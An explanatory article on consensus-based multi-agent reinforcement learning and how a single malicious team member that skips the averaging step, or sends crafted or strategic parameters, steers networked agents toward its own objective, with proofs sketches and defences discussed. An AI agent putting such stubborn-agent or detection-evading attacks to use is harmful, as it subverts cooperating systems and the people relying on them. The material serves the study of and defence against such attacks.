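# How one malicious agent can steer consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning

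## How networked agents learn a shared objective from private rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a decision-maker, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. Consensus-based methods are cooperative. The agents aim to maximise the team's average reward, although each sees only its own reward and no central computer gathers the rewards or directs the agents. They repeatedly send their estimates to their neighbours in a communication network and average what they receive, until they all hold nearly the same estimates. Proposed applications include sensor networks, robot teams, unmanned vehicles and power grids.

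*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) showed that a single agent can steer a team of networked agents toward its own objective by ignoring the other agents' estimates. The attack targets the algorithm from *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018). It changes very little of that algorithm, so the algorithm needs careful explanation first.

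The 2018 paper lists "robustness against malicious attacks" among the advantages of its algorithms over a central controller. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) argues that a controller is an easy target and that the whole system fails when the controller malfunctions. This argument holds for an outsider who attacks the controller, but not for a member of the network that misbehaves. The 2019 review names adversarial agents as a direction for future work.

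### The decision process

The standard model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The networked version has $N$ agents. At time $t$ they all observe the global state $s_t$, and each agent $i$ chooses its own action $a_t^i$. These actions form the joint action $a_t$, which together with $s_t$ determines the probabilities of the next state $s_{t+1}$. Agent $i$ then receives a reward $r_{t+1}^i$. A graph represents which pairs of agents can exchange messages at time $t$, and its links may change over time.

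Everyone sees the state and the joint action. Only agent $i$ sees $r^i$. The rewards can differ because the agents may have different tasks: in the simulated grid of Figura and colleagues, each agent loses reward in proportion to the distance from its own target cell and loses more for collisions. What the team cares about is the mean,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i(s,a),$$

and the shared goal is to maximise its discounted sum over time,

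$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of all the agents' policies. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The agents in the 2018 paper maximised the long-run average reward per step, without discounting, so they also tracked and shared a running estimate of that average. Figura and colleagues used the discounted version, which drops this estimate and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

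### Values, surprises, critics and actors

The value function $V(s)$ is the discounted reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if everyone keeps to the current policies. True values satisfy a consistency condition: the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state that follows. The temporal-difference error measures how far one observed step departs from this condition. For the team it is

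$$\bar r_{t+1}+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Suppose the current state has an estimated value of 10, the step brings a reward of 1, and the next state has an estimated value of 12. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error is $1+10.8-10=1.8$, which is positive because the step went better than expected.

An actor-critic algorithm uses the temporal-difference error twice. The critic is the agent's estimate of value, and a positive error raises the estimate for the state just left. The actor chooses actions, and a positive error makes the action just taken more likely in future. The actor's update relies on the action's advantage, which *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) defines as the value of the action minus the value of the state. The advantage measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. If the value function is exact, the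 temporal-difference error equals the advantage on average, so the agent can learn from this one noisy number at each step.

Real problems have too many states to list their values in a table. Five agents on a 36-cell grid already have about 60.5 million joint states. The critic is therefore a function with adjustable parameters $v$, which the convergence proofs assume is linear in $v$: $V(s;v)=\varphi(s)^\top v$, where the features $\varphi(s)$ are fixed numerical functions of the state. The actor of agent $i$ is a policy $\pi^i(a^i\mid s;\theta^i)$. A small step of $\theta^i$ in the direction $\psi_t^i=\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t;\theta^i)$ makes the chosen action more likely.

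Zhang and colleagues proved a version of the policy gradient theorem for this setting. To improve the team's return, agent $i$ should move $\theta^i$ along $\psi^i$, scaled by the team's advantage. The agent can compute $\psi^i$ alone, without knowing how the others choose their actions, but it can't compute the team's advantage alone because that depends on rewards it never sees.

### One round of the algorithm

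Their Algorithm 2 avoids this by adding a third component to the critic and actor. Each agent keeps a reward model, an estimate $\hat r(s,a;\lambda)=f(s,a)^\top\lambda$ of the team-average reward, with its own features $f$ and parameters $\lambda$. At the start of a round, agent $i$ holds $\lambda_t^i$, $v_t^i$ and $\theta_t^i$, and has just observed the joint action, the new state and its private reward. In the discounted form, it then takes the following steps.

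1. It corrects the reward model towards its own reward:
$$\tilde\lambda_t^i=\lambda_t^i+\alpha_{v,t}\left[r_{t+1}^i-\hat r(s_t,a_t;\lambda_t^i)\right]f(s_t,a_t).$$

2. It computes a local temporal-difference error, again from its own reward, and corrects the critic:
$$\delta_t^i=r_{t+1}^i-\left[V(s_t;v_t^i)-\gamma V(s_{t+1};v_t^i)\right],\qquad \tilde v_t^i=v_t^i+\alpha_{v,t}\,\delta_t^i\,\varphi(s_t).$$

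3. It computes a second error, with the reward model's output in place of the private reward, and moves the actor:
$$\Delta_t^i=\delta_t^i-r_{t+1}^i+\hat r(s_t,a_t;\lambda_t^i),\qquad \theta_{t+1}^i=\theta_t^i+\alpha_{\theta,t}\,\Delta_t^i\,\psi_t^i.$$

4. It sends $\tilde\lambda_t^i$ and $\tilde v_t^i$ to its neighbours and takes its next action from the updated policy.

5. It replaces its parameters by a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters:
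$$\lambda_{t+1}^i=\sum_{k}c_t(i,k)\,\tilde\lambda_t^k,\qquad v_{t+1}^i=\sum_{k}c_t(i,k)\,\tilde v_t^k.$$

The first two items are the local step and the last is the consensus step. The numbers $\alpha_{v,t}$ and $\alpha_{\theta,t}$ are step sizes, and $c_t(i,k)$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $k$. Agents share only the two parameter lists, never their rewards or policies, and Zhang and colleagues count this privacy as one of the method's advantages. However, as Figura and colleagues point out, all agents must use the same features, since otherwise an average of their parameters would be meaningless.

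### Why there are two errors

A two-agent example shows why each agent computes two nearly identical errors per round, one of them using its private reward instead of the team average. Suppose a joint action gives agent 1 a reward of 4 and agent 2 a reward of −6, so the team average is −1. For simplicity, assume that all value estimates start at zero and that each agent weights the other's parameters equally with its own.

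The local errors are then 4 and −6, so agent 1 moves its critic up by four units and agent 2 moves its critic down by six. The consensus step averages these changes to −1 for both agents, which is exactly the step the team-average reward would have produced. More generally, Lee and Panagou (2026) explain in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that local steps from private rewards are biased with respect to the team objective, and that the consensus step compensates for the bias.

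The actors get no such correction, because the algorithm never averages $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$, the parameters that govern each agent's choices. If agent 1 used its local error of 4 to update its actor, it would learn to repeat an action that hurts the team. The actor's update therefore has to use the team's reward, and since no agent can observe that reward, each needs a model of it. Once these models have learned that this action is worth −1 to the team, both agents compute $\Delta=-1$ and both actors make their part in the action less likely.

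The reward model itself can learn from private rewards for the same reason as the critic. With full access to the rewards, the agents would choose $\lambda$ to minimise the squared gap between $\hat r$ and $\bar r$, weighted by how often each state and action occurs. For any candidate estimate $x$ at a given state and action,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(x-r^i\right)^2=\left(x-\bar r\right)^2+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left(r^i-\bar r\right)^2.$$

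The last term does not depend on $x$, so fitting all the private rewards at once is equivalent to fitting their average. In the example, the number that best fits both 4 and −6 is −1. The left-hand side is a sum with one term per agent, so each agent can work on its own term while the consensus step accounts for the others. The reward model needs the private rewards because they are the system's only real measurements of reward. If it learned from its own output, the error it is trained to reduce would always be zero.

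This arrangement also means that every actor takes its instructions from two sets of parameters which the network has had a hand in.

### Balanced weights

All of this depends on fair averaging. The weights $c_t(i,k)$ form the consensus matrix $C_t$, with one row for each receiving agent and one column for each sending agent. Every row must sum to one so that each agent computes a proper average. Zhang and colleagues also require every column to sum to one, at least in expectation. A column's sum is the total weight that all agents, including the sender, give to the sender's parameters, so this requirement gives every agent the same total influence.

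One rule that achieves this with local information is the Metropolis rule. Two linked agents give each other the weight $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the larger of their two numbers of neighbours, and each agent keeps the remainder for itself. For three agents in a line the matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the agents start with the values 6, 0 and 3, one round of averaging gives 4, 3 and 2, and the next gives about 3.67, 3 and 2.33. The values approach 3, which is their mean at every stage. Rows that sum to one bring the values together if the network is connected, and columns that sum to one keep the mean unchanged.

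The same property carries over to learning. Write $\bar\lambda_t$ for the mean of all agents' reward-model parameters. Lee and Panagou average the local and consensus steps over the agents, and because each column sums to one the weights drop out:

$$\bar\lambda_{t+1}=\bar\lambda_t+\alpha_{v,t}\left[\bar r_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)^\top\bar\lambda_t\right]f(s_t,a_t).$$

This is the update that a single learner with access to the team-average reward would make. No agent knows $\bar r_{t+1}$ or performs this update, but the average of the agents' parameters changes as if one did. The same calculation works for the critic.

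Zhang and colleagues let the matrix be random because links fail and some schemes let only a random pair of agents communicate at a time, so they require balanced columns only on average. Their other conditions are mild. Agents give no weight to agents they have no link to, every positive weight stays above a fixed minimum, the averaging shrinks disagreement in expectation, and, given the past, the weights are independent of the current rewards. They note that each agent can satisfy the row condition on its own. The column condition depends on the weights that different agents choose, and one agent that stops averaging is enough to break it.

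### Two speeds of learning

The critic estimates the value of the current policies, but the actors change those policies every round. To handle this, the algorithm shrinks both the actor's and the critic's step sizes towards zero, and shrinks the actor's faster, so that $\alpha_{\theta,t}/\alpha_{v,t}\to0$. The policies eventually change so slowly relative to the critic's estimates that the estimates nearly keep up with them. This is called two-timescale stochastic approximation, and it lets the convergence proof have two stages. The first holds the policies fixed and shows that the estimates converge. The second studies how the policies slowly change, treating the estimates as already converged.

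Each sequence must also have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. The first condition lets the parameters move as far as necessary, and the second makes the accumulated noise die out. For example, $\alpha_{v,t}=t^{-0.6}$ and $\alpha_{\theta,t}=t^{-1}$ meet these requirements. After 100 rounds, the actor's step is about a sixth of the critic's, and after 100,000 rounds it is a hundredth.

Practice is looser than this. Lee and Panagou's simulations used fixed learning rates of 0.01 for the critic and reward model and 0.001 for the actor, with ten critic and reward-model updates for each actor update. The separation may not be essential. *Finite-Time Analysis of Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Luo and Li, 2022) studies a close relative of Algorithm 2 whose step sizes are all of the same order, and shows that it reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples that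 grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### What honest agents achieve

If every agent follows the rules, the estimates of all agents converge with probability one to the same limits, for any fixed policies. In the discounted setting the limits $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$ are the unique solutions of

$$F^\top D_\theta^{s,a}\left(\bar R-F\lambda_\theta\right)=0,\qquad \Phi^\top D_\theta^{s}\left(\bar R_\theta+\gamma P_\theta\Phi v_\theta-\Phi v_\theta\right)=0.$$

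The matrices $F$ and $\Phi$ stack the features of the reward model and the critic. The two $D$ matrices hold the frequencies with which the policies visit each state, or each state and action, and $P_\theta$ holds the probabilities of moving between states. $\bar R$ lists the team-average reward for every state and action, and $\bar R_\theta$ lists that reward's average in each state under the current policies. The first equation makes $\lambda_\theta$ the best weighted least-squares fit to the team-average reward. The second sets $v_\theta$ to the point where ordinary temporal-difference learning would converge if every agent could see everyone's reward. The only rewards in either equation are team averages, and these terms matter most once an agent misbehaves.

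The result for the actors is weaker. Their parameters converge to a stable resting point of the average actor step, which Zhang and colleagues describe as close to a local optimum of the team's objective if the reward model and critic fit well. If they fit badly, their errors distort the direction of the actors' updates. Discounting adds a smaller discrepancy, because the agents learn from the states they visit, whereas the exact gradient of the discounted objective gives more weight to early states. Lee and Panagou therefore call the actor's direction a surrogate for the gradient. The guarantee is no stronger for a single actor-critic learner with linear features.

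The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agents find the best joint policy. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder setting, in which agents see only their own part of the network. It concludes that decentralised policy optimisation can in general guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is small. Its global guarantee requires adding a term to the objective that rewards randomness in the policies.

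The original proofs also hold only for linear models and only in the limit of infinitely many rounds, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in the 2019 review. Luo and Li have since addressed the need for infinitely many rounds. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) went beyond linear models by proving convergence for a purpose-built neural network. Its agents still keep their rewards private, exchange critic parameters with their neighbours and update their actors alone. Researchers are still building on the original design and defending it after eight years, and in September 2026 Lee and Panagou kept Algorithm 2's local updates unchanged and used the plain algorithm as their baseline.

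All these guarantees for the team objective assume that the agents carry out the updates as written. Figura and colleagues dropped that assumption for one agent. Earlier work on attacks in reinforcement learning had mostly looked at outsiders who tamper with the data or the rewards, but the malicious agent in this study is a team member with its own reward, its own links and the same standing as the others. They asked whether such an agent could prevent the algorithm from converging or, worse, let it converge while making the other agents optimise an objective that the attacker chose.

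## What the malicious agent does differently

The malicious agent, written $j$, runs almost the same algorithm as its teammates. It completes the first four steps of each round and sends $\tilde\lambda_t^j$ and $\tilde v_t^j$ to its neighbours on schedule, but it ignores the parameters they send it. Its only deviation, as Figura and colleagues put it, is that "the adversary omits the consensus step".

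In the consensus matrix, this means $c_t(j,j)=1$ and $c_t(j,k)=0$ for every other agent $k$. The averaging formula then leaves the agent's parameters as they were after the local step:

$$\lambda_{t+1}^j=\tilde\lambda_t^j,\qquad v_{t+1}^j=\tilde v_t^j.$$

For three agents in a line, with agent 1 malicious, the Metropolis matrix becomes

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

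Only the first row differs from the honest matrix. Every row still sums to one, but the columns now sum to 4/3, 2/3 and 1. Agent 1 has gained influence at the expense of agent 2, the neighbour whose input it now ignores, even though agents 2 and 3 still follow the rules. Figura and colleagues therefore keep the row condition and drop the column condition. The extra weight is only a third of a unit, but its effect accumulates over many rounds because agent 1 keeps influencing the others without being influenced by them.

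Without the consensus step, agent $j$ is an ordinary single-agent learner. Its critic and reward model learn from $r^j$ alone, so the reward model estimates the agent's own reward instead of the team's, and its actor learns to increase the agent's own return. The agent sees its own reward directly, so it could train its actor without a reward model, but the reward model is useful to the attack because the neighbours average it into theirs.

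### What the attack needs

Agent $j$ does not need to know the other agents' rewards. It also does not need access to their memory, because they incorporate its parameters in their own consensus steps. It sends the same values to every neighbour, so neighbours that compared their messages would find no discrepancy. The values need not be extreme, because they are the parameters that a lone learner with reward $r^j$ would hold, and the convergence theorem assumes that all rewards, including invented ones, are bounded.

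The malicious agent needs the features that all the agents share and a network path from itself to every cooperative agent. Any ordinary member of a connected team has both. An agent without bad intentions can produce the same row in the matrix as a malicious agent if its receiver fails and it falls back on its own parameters.

Figura and colleagues acknowledge that broader attacks are possible, with several adversaries or arbitrary parameter updates, but they studied one agent with one deviation to keep the analysis simple. This narrow scope strengthens a result about fragility, because any attacker with greater powers could carry out the same attack.

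### The two objectives

The cooperative agents and the malicious agent want to maximise different quantities:

$$J^+(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_{t+1}^i\right],\qquad J^-(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r_{t+1}^j\right].$$

Agent $j$ directly controls only $\theta^j$, but its return depends on what everyone does, so it gains if the others also work for $J^-$.

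The reward $r^j$ can come from the environment or be invented by the agent. In the formal model it is a function of the global state, the joint action and the next state, all of which agent $j$ observes. An invented reward can therefore depend on the other agents' behaviour. On the simulated grid, for example, agent 1 could give itself a point whenever agent 3 stands in a corner. Using such a reward while averaging honestly would be a different attack, which would also distort the team average.

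Figura and colleagues include the malicious agent's reward in the team average. Follow-up work from November 2021 averages over the cooperative agents only, as do Ye, Figura and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. With $\mathcal N^+$ for the set of cooperative agents, their objective is

$$J^+(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal N^+|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+}r_{t+1}^i\right].$$

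The choice of which agents to average over can determine whether an attack appears to help or harm the team. Suppose that in a team of five, each of the four cooperative agents normally earns 1 per step and the fifth agent earns 0. Under attack, the four earn 0 and the fifth records an invented reward of 10. The average over the cooperative agents falls from 1 to 0, but the average over all five rises from 0.8 to 2 solely because of the invented reward.

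The case for counting the malicious agent's reward is stronger if that reward is real, because a robot that reaches its own target has achieved part of the team's original objective. But averaging over all agents offsets the cooperative agents' losses with the malicious agent's gain, so the average over the cooperative agents alone better measures how much the attack harms them.

Ye and colleagues also specify that the cooperative agents should be compared with the best policy available while the adversaries are acting in the environment, which may differ from the best policy in their absence. A malicious robot that parks in a narrow corridor harms the others even if they ignore all its messages, and no method of averaging can clear the corridor. A fair test of a defence should therefore measure how far the cooperative agents fall short of what they could achieve with the corridor blocked.

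### Greedy, faulty and strategic agents

The November 2021 follow-up defines three kinds of misbehaviour. In each, the agent is stubborn, meaning that it transmits values but gives its neighbours' values no weight.

A greedy agent carries out the 2021 attack using its true local reward. Figura and colleagues simulated this version, in which the adversary's reward has the same form as everyone else's. The agent's parameters reflect its actual experience. Any harm to the team is a side effect, and its size depends on how much the agent's interests conflict with the others'.

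A faulty agent sends the same parameters in every round. It has no objective, and a stuck device could behave this way by accident. Unlike the greedy agent's parameters, the faulty agent's parameters need not describe any agent's reward.

A strategic agent sets out to do harm. It trains the estimates it broadcasts on the negative of the cooperative agents' mean reward,

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal N^+|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N^+}r_{t+1}^i.$$

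If a joint action gives two cooperative agents rewards of 4 and −6, their mean reward is −1, and the strategic agent trains on the negative of that, +1. Cooperative agents that adopt its estimates will learn to favour an action that gives them a negative reward on average. The strategic agent also keeps a private critic to train its own policy, so it can send messages that harm the team while still choosing actions that benefit itself.

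Unlike the greedy agent, this version needs to know the cooperative agents' private rewards. On the grid, it could calculate them from the visible positions if it knew every agent's target cell. Where rewards depend on something hidden, such as a company's costs, the attacker would need a leak or a good guess.

### Byzantine agents

Designers of defences usually assume a much stronger opponent called a Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing. As Ye and colleagues define it, this agent can follow any policy and send arbitrary values that differ from one neighbour to the next. The cooperative agents don't know its objective or identity. Greedy, faulty and strategic agents are all special cases.

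A greedy agent pulls everyone towards the same estimates. A Byzantine agent has more power because it can send different values to different neighbours, and it can work against agreement itself by telling one neighbour that a state is excellent and another that it is terrible. Ye and colleagues still limit Byzantine agents in their proofs by assuming that there are at most $H$ of them, with $H$ known. Their result about the cooperative agents' policies also assumes that the Byzantine agents' policies eventually converge.

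In a weaker threat model, all the agents are honest, but an attacker can alter or drop up to $F$ messages in transit at each time step. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Lee and Panagou, calls this a Byzantine edge attack. They chose this model because learning exactly optimal values is generally impossible when the agents themselves may be Byzantine. In their defence, each agent relays its neighbours' messages so that a receiver can compare several copies of the same message. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) applies this defence to Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state. In this version, a receiver accepts a value only if at least $3F+1$ identical copies arrive.

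That check would not stop the 2021 attack, because the malicious agent sends every neighbour the same message, the neighbours relay it faithfully, and all the copies match. Relaying can confirm that a message came from agent $j$, but not whether agent $j$ averaged before sending it.

### An attack on one chosen agent

The 2021 attack affects the whole team at once. *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that targets a single agent. An outside adversary picks a target, $\tau$, and one of its neighbours, the victim $\nu$, and rewrites the parameters that the victim broadcasts. The adversary also trains a virtual agent on a harmful policy and tries to move the target's parameters towards the virtual agent's parameters, $w^A$.

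Suppose the target takes a plain average over its neighbourhood of $n_\tau$ agents, itself included. Write $\tilde w^l$ for agent $l$'s parameters before averaging, and $\beta$ for the fraction of the distance to $w^A$ that the adversary wants the target to cover in one round. The adversary then sends, in the victim's name,

$$n_\tau\left[\tilde w^\tau-\beta\left(\tilde w^\tau-w^A\right)\right]-\sum_{l\neq\nu}\tilde w^l,$$

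where the sum runs over the rest of the neighbourhood, including the target. The subtraction cancels everyone else's contribution. Take a single parameter, with the target at 10, two other neighbours at 9 and 11, a goal of $w^A=0$ and $\beta=0.1$. The target should end the round at 9, so the adversary sends $4\times9-30=6$, and the average of 10, 9, 11 and 6 is indeed 9.

To compute that 6, the adversary had to know every value in the target's neighbourhood in that round. Bhowmick and colleagues assume it knows them, along with the agents' network architecture, averaging rule and communication graph. The malicious agent of 2021 needs none of these values, because it doesn't try to control what values its neighbours reach in any particular round. It can also take many rounds to reach its goal. To reach its goal in one round, the adversary in the example would have to send −30, which would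 stand out among values near 10.

Bhowmick and colleagues' agents learn in separate environments, so one agent's actions can't affect another. Because these agents average their actors as well as their critics, the malicious agent can push a harmful policy directly into the target. In the algorithm that Figura and colleagues attacked, each actor stays private, so the malicious agent can influence it only through the critic and the reward model.

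### Outsiders and opponents

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates attacks during training from attacks on finished policies. Training-time attackers typically poison the rewards or the environment, or alter observations or actions, to make an agent learn a policy the attacker chose. The 2021 attack has the same aim, but the only reward the malicious agent tampers with is its own. The 2025 paper also points out that interfering with training is not always feasible. A malicious team member doesn't face this obstacle because it already takes part in training.

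*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) surveys attacks on finished policies, reviewing 57 papers and sorting the attacks into five types. Three types alter another agent's actions, observations or messages. In the fourth, "malicious communications", the attacker sends messages of its own. In the fifth, "natural adversarial examples", the attacker does harm only through its own actions, as when an opponent in a game finds moves that confuse a trained player. The published version, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), still focuses on execution, so the 2021 attack is outside its scope.

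Malicious communications come closest to the 2021 attack. Standen and colleagues found only two papers on them, and in one, the researchers trained a team, froze its policies and then trained an adversary to exploit it. Such messages can mislead the team only while the adversary keeps sending them. The 2021 attack changes what the agents learn, so the others keep the resulting policies even if the malicious agent leaves after training. Standen and colleagues also suggest that malicious messages may be easier to defend against than altered ones, because they don't come from a trusted source. That reason does not apply to the 2021 attack, whose messages come from a trusted teammate.

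A malicious agent avoids problems faced by attackers who intercept messages. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) treats choosing which messages to alter, and when, as central to an effective attack, and lists avoiding detection as one of the attacker's two goals. A malicious agent doesn't have to make that choice, because the algorithm already requires it to send its parameters to all its neighbours in every round.

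## What averaging converges to when one agent never averages

The malicious agent's power comes from the consensus step, and the reason is easiest to see with learning switched off. If each agent holds a single number, $x_t$ lists all these numbers and the weights stay fixed, then

$$x_{t+1}=C\,x_t.$$

A list of parameters behaves the same way, entry by entry.

This rule comes from the study of opinions. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) credits an early version to the social psychologist French and its generalisation to DeGroot, who proposed it as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. French mainly wanted to measure social power, which is a person's ability to control the group's final opinion. The rule only roughly describes people and language models that argue in text. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) cautions that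 a fixed, balanced matrix leaves out the effects of verbosity and rhetorical dominance among such models. The rule is exact for agents that average lists of parameters by formula, because these effects don't arise.

### Each agent's share of the outcome

To find out what the agents will agree on, look for weights $p_1,\dots,p_N$ that are not negative, sum to one and satisfy

$$p^\top C=p^\top.$$

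Such a $p$ is a left eigenvector of $C$ for eigenvalue 1, so $p^\top x_{t+1}=p^\top C x_t=p^\top x_t$, and the weighted sum $\sum_i p_i x_i$ never changes. If all the agents eventually hold the same number, that number must equal the initial weighted sum. The weight $p_i$ is therefore agent $i$'s share of the outcome, or its social power in French's sense.

With balanced weights, every column of $C$ sums to one and every agent has the share $1/N$. Otherwise, the shares differ. In the tutorial's example, three agents in a line each average equally over themselves and their neighbours. Their shares are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, because the middle agent has two listeners. If the agents start with 6, 0 and 3, they agree on about 2.57 instead of the mean, 3.

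If agent $j$ is stubborn, setting $p_j=1$ and all other shares to zero solves the equation. Multiplying $C$ by this $p$ picks out row $j$, whose only non-zero entry is the 1 on the diagonal, so the result is $p$ itself. The outcome therefore depends only on agent $j$'s starting value. Figura and colleagues started from this known fact about averaging.

The argument applies only if the agents reach agreement. If every agent gives itself some weight, they agree from any starting values if and only if at least one agent has paths of influence to all the others. A stubborn agent has to be that agent, because no path leads into it. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves agreement with a stubborn agent under weaker assumptions than earlier work, and extends the result to a model in which each opinion is a random yes-or-no variable.

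In the line of three agents with Metropolis weights, honest averaging from 6, 0 and 3 leads to 3. With agent 1 stubborn at 6, the values are 6, 3 and 2 after one round and 6, 3.67 and 2.33 after two. These early rounds look much like honest averaging, and agent 3 even moves away from 6 in the first. But after 20 rounds agents 2 and 3 hold about 5.80 and 5.68, and both are still rising towards 6. They can't go past 6 because an average never lies outside the range of the numbers that go into it. The malicious agent must therefore hold the value it wants the others to reach.

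The same equation also covers an agent that still averages, but only a little. Take five fully connected agents, four of which give every agent a weight of 1/5. The fifth gives itself the weight $s$ and splits the rest equally. Its share works out as

$$p=\frac{1}{6-5s}.$$

An honest agent has $s=1/5$ and determines a fifth of the outcome. At $s=0.9$ an agent's share is two thirds, and at $s=0.99$ it is about 95%, so an agent that still averages a little in every round can have nearly as much influence as one that never averages.

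### How quickly the others follow

Five fully connected agents with weights of 1/5 also make up the network that Figura and colleagues simulated. They don't calculate how fast the malicious agent's value takes over in it, but the calculation is short. Let the malicious agent hold the value $a$, and let $m_t$ be the mean of the four cooperative agents. Each of them computes the same average, so

$$m_{t+1}=\tfrac15 a+\tfrac45 m_t,\qquad a-m_{t+1}=0.8\,(a-m_t).$$

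The gap between the malicious agent's value and the others' shrinks by a fifth in every round. About 11% of it is left after 10 rounds and about 1% after 20. If the malicious agent stays at 10 and the others start at 0, they move to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88.

In a fully connected team of $N$ agents with equal weights, each round multiplies the gap by $1-1/N$. Five agents need about three rounds to halve the gap, while 101 agents need about 70. With averaging alone, a larger team delays the takeover but doesn't prevent it.

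The cooperative agents still converge to the malicious agent's value if only one of them gives it weight, provided that the others give weight to that cooperative agent. Suppose that agent 2 still gives the malicious agent a weight of 1/5, while the other three cooperative agents ignore it and average equally over the four cooperative agents. Let $S$ be the sum of the four cooperative agents' gaps from the malicious agent's value. In the next round, agent 2's gap is $S/5$ and the other three gaps are $S/4$ each, so the new sum is $0.95\,S$. The sum now takes about 90 rounds to shrink to 1% of its initial value, but it still goes to zero.

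### Adding the agents' own learning

One might expect the cooperative agents' local steps, which correct their estimates from their own rewards, to hold the malicious agent in check. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, studied this combination in a simpler problem. Each agent $i$ has a private convex function $f_i$, and the team wants the number that minimises the average of all these functions. In every round, each agent averages and then takes a step down the slope of its own function:

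$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_k c_t(i,k)\,x_k(t)-\alpha_t\,d_i(t).$$

Here $d_i(t)$ is the slope (strictly, a subgradient) of $f_i$ at the averaged value, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The reward model's update has nearly this form, with the model's squared error as the private function, except that the local step comes before averaging.

Their Lemma 3.4 extends the left-eigenvector account to learning. It assumes that the slopes are bounded, that each agent's weight on itself stays above a fixed minimum, and that in every round some agent has paths to all the others along links whose weights also stay above that minimum. The step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. If the weight matrices of all rounds share a left eigenvector $q$ for eigenvalue 1, all agents converge to a minimiser of

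$$\sum_{i=1}^N q_i f_i(x).$$

With balanced weights, this is the team's objective. If a stubborn agent $j$ keeps learning from its own function $f_j$, then $q$ has a 1 for that agent and zeros for all the others, so the whole network minimises $f_j$. The other agents' functions drop out, even though those agents still take gradient steps on them.

The malicious agent doesn't have to learn. According to Proposition 4.3 in the same paper, an agent that holds a constant value $\bar x$ makes all the others converge to $\bar x$ if it has a path to each of them and the step sizes go to zero. Sundaram and Gharesifard acknowledge that a suitable check might detect such a simple deviation, but they also prove that an adversary can always find a way to avoid detection.

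The cooperative agents' corrections have little lasting effect because repeated averaging with a stubborn agent erodes them. Suppose that in some round the local steps raise the cooperative agents' mean by 1. In an honest team, averaging spreads this correction among the agents but keeps it in the team's mean, so small steps can eventually add up to a large change. In the five-agent team with a stubborn member, each averaging removes a fifth of the remaining correction, and only about a tenth is left after ten rounds. New corrections keep arriving, but they get smaller as the step sizes shrink. Even though the step sizes have an infinite sum, the corrections don't build up, because the old ones fade before the new ones arrive.

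If no slope exceeds $L$, a local step can widen the gap to the malicious agent's constant value by at most $\alpha_t L$, while averaging removes a fifth of the gap. With a constant step size $\alpha$, the gap would settle at no more than $5\alpha L$, and it goes to zero as the step size does. For $L=10$, the bound is 0.5 at a step size of 0.01 and 0.05 at a step size of 0.001.

The lemma doesn't directly cover the critic, because temporal-difference learning is not gradient descent on a fixed function. Figura and colleagues therefore needed a separate convergence proof.

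### How a malicious agent can prevent convergence

Figura and colleagues proved that a malicious agent can change what the other agents converge to, but their theorem doesn't show that it can prevent convergence. In the attack they analyse, the malicious agent learns with step sizes that shrink to zero, so its own estimates converge and the other agents' estimates converge with them. An agent would have to behave differently to stop the others from converging.

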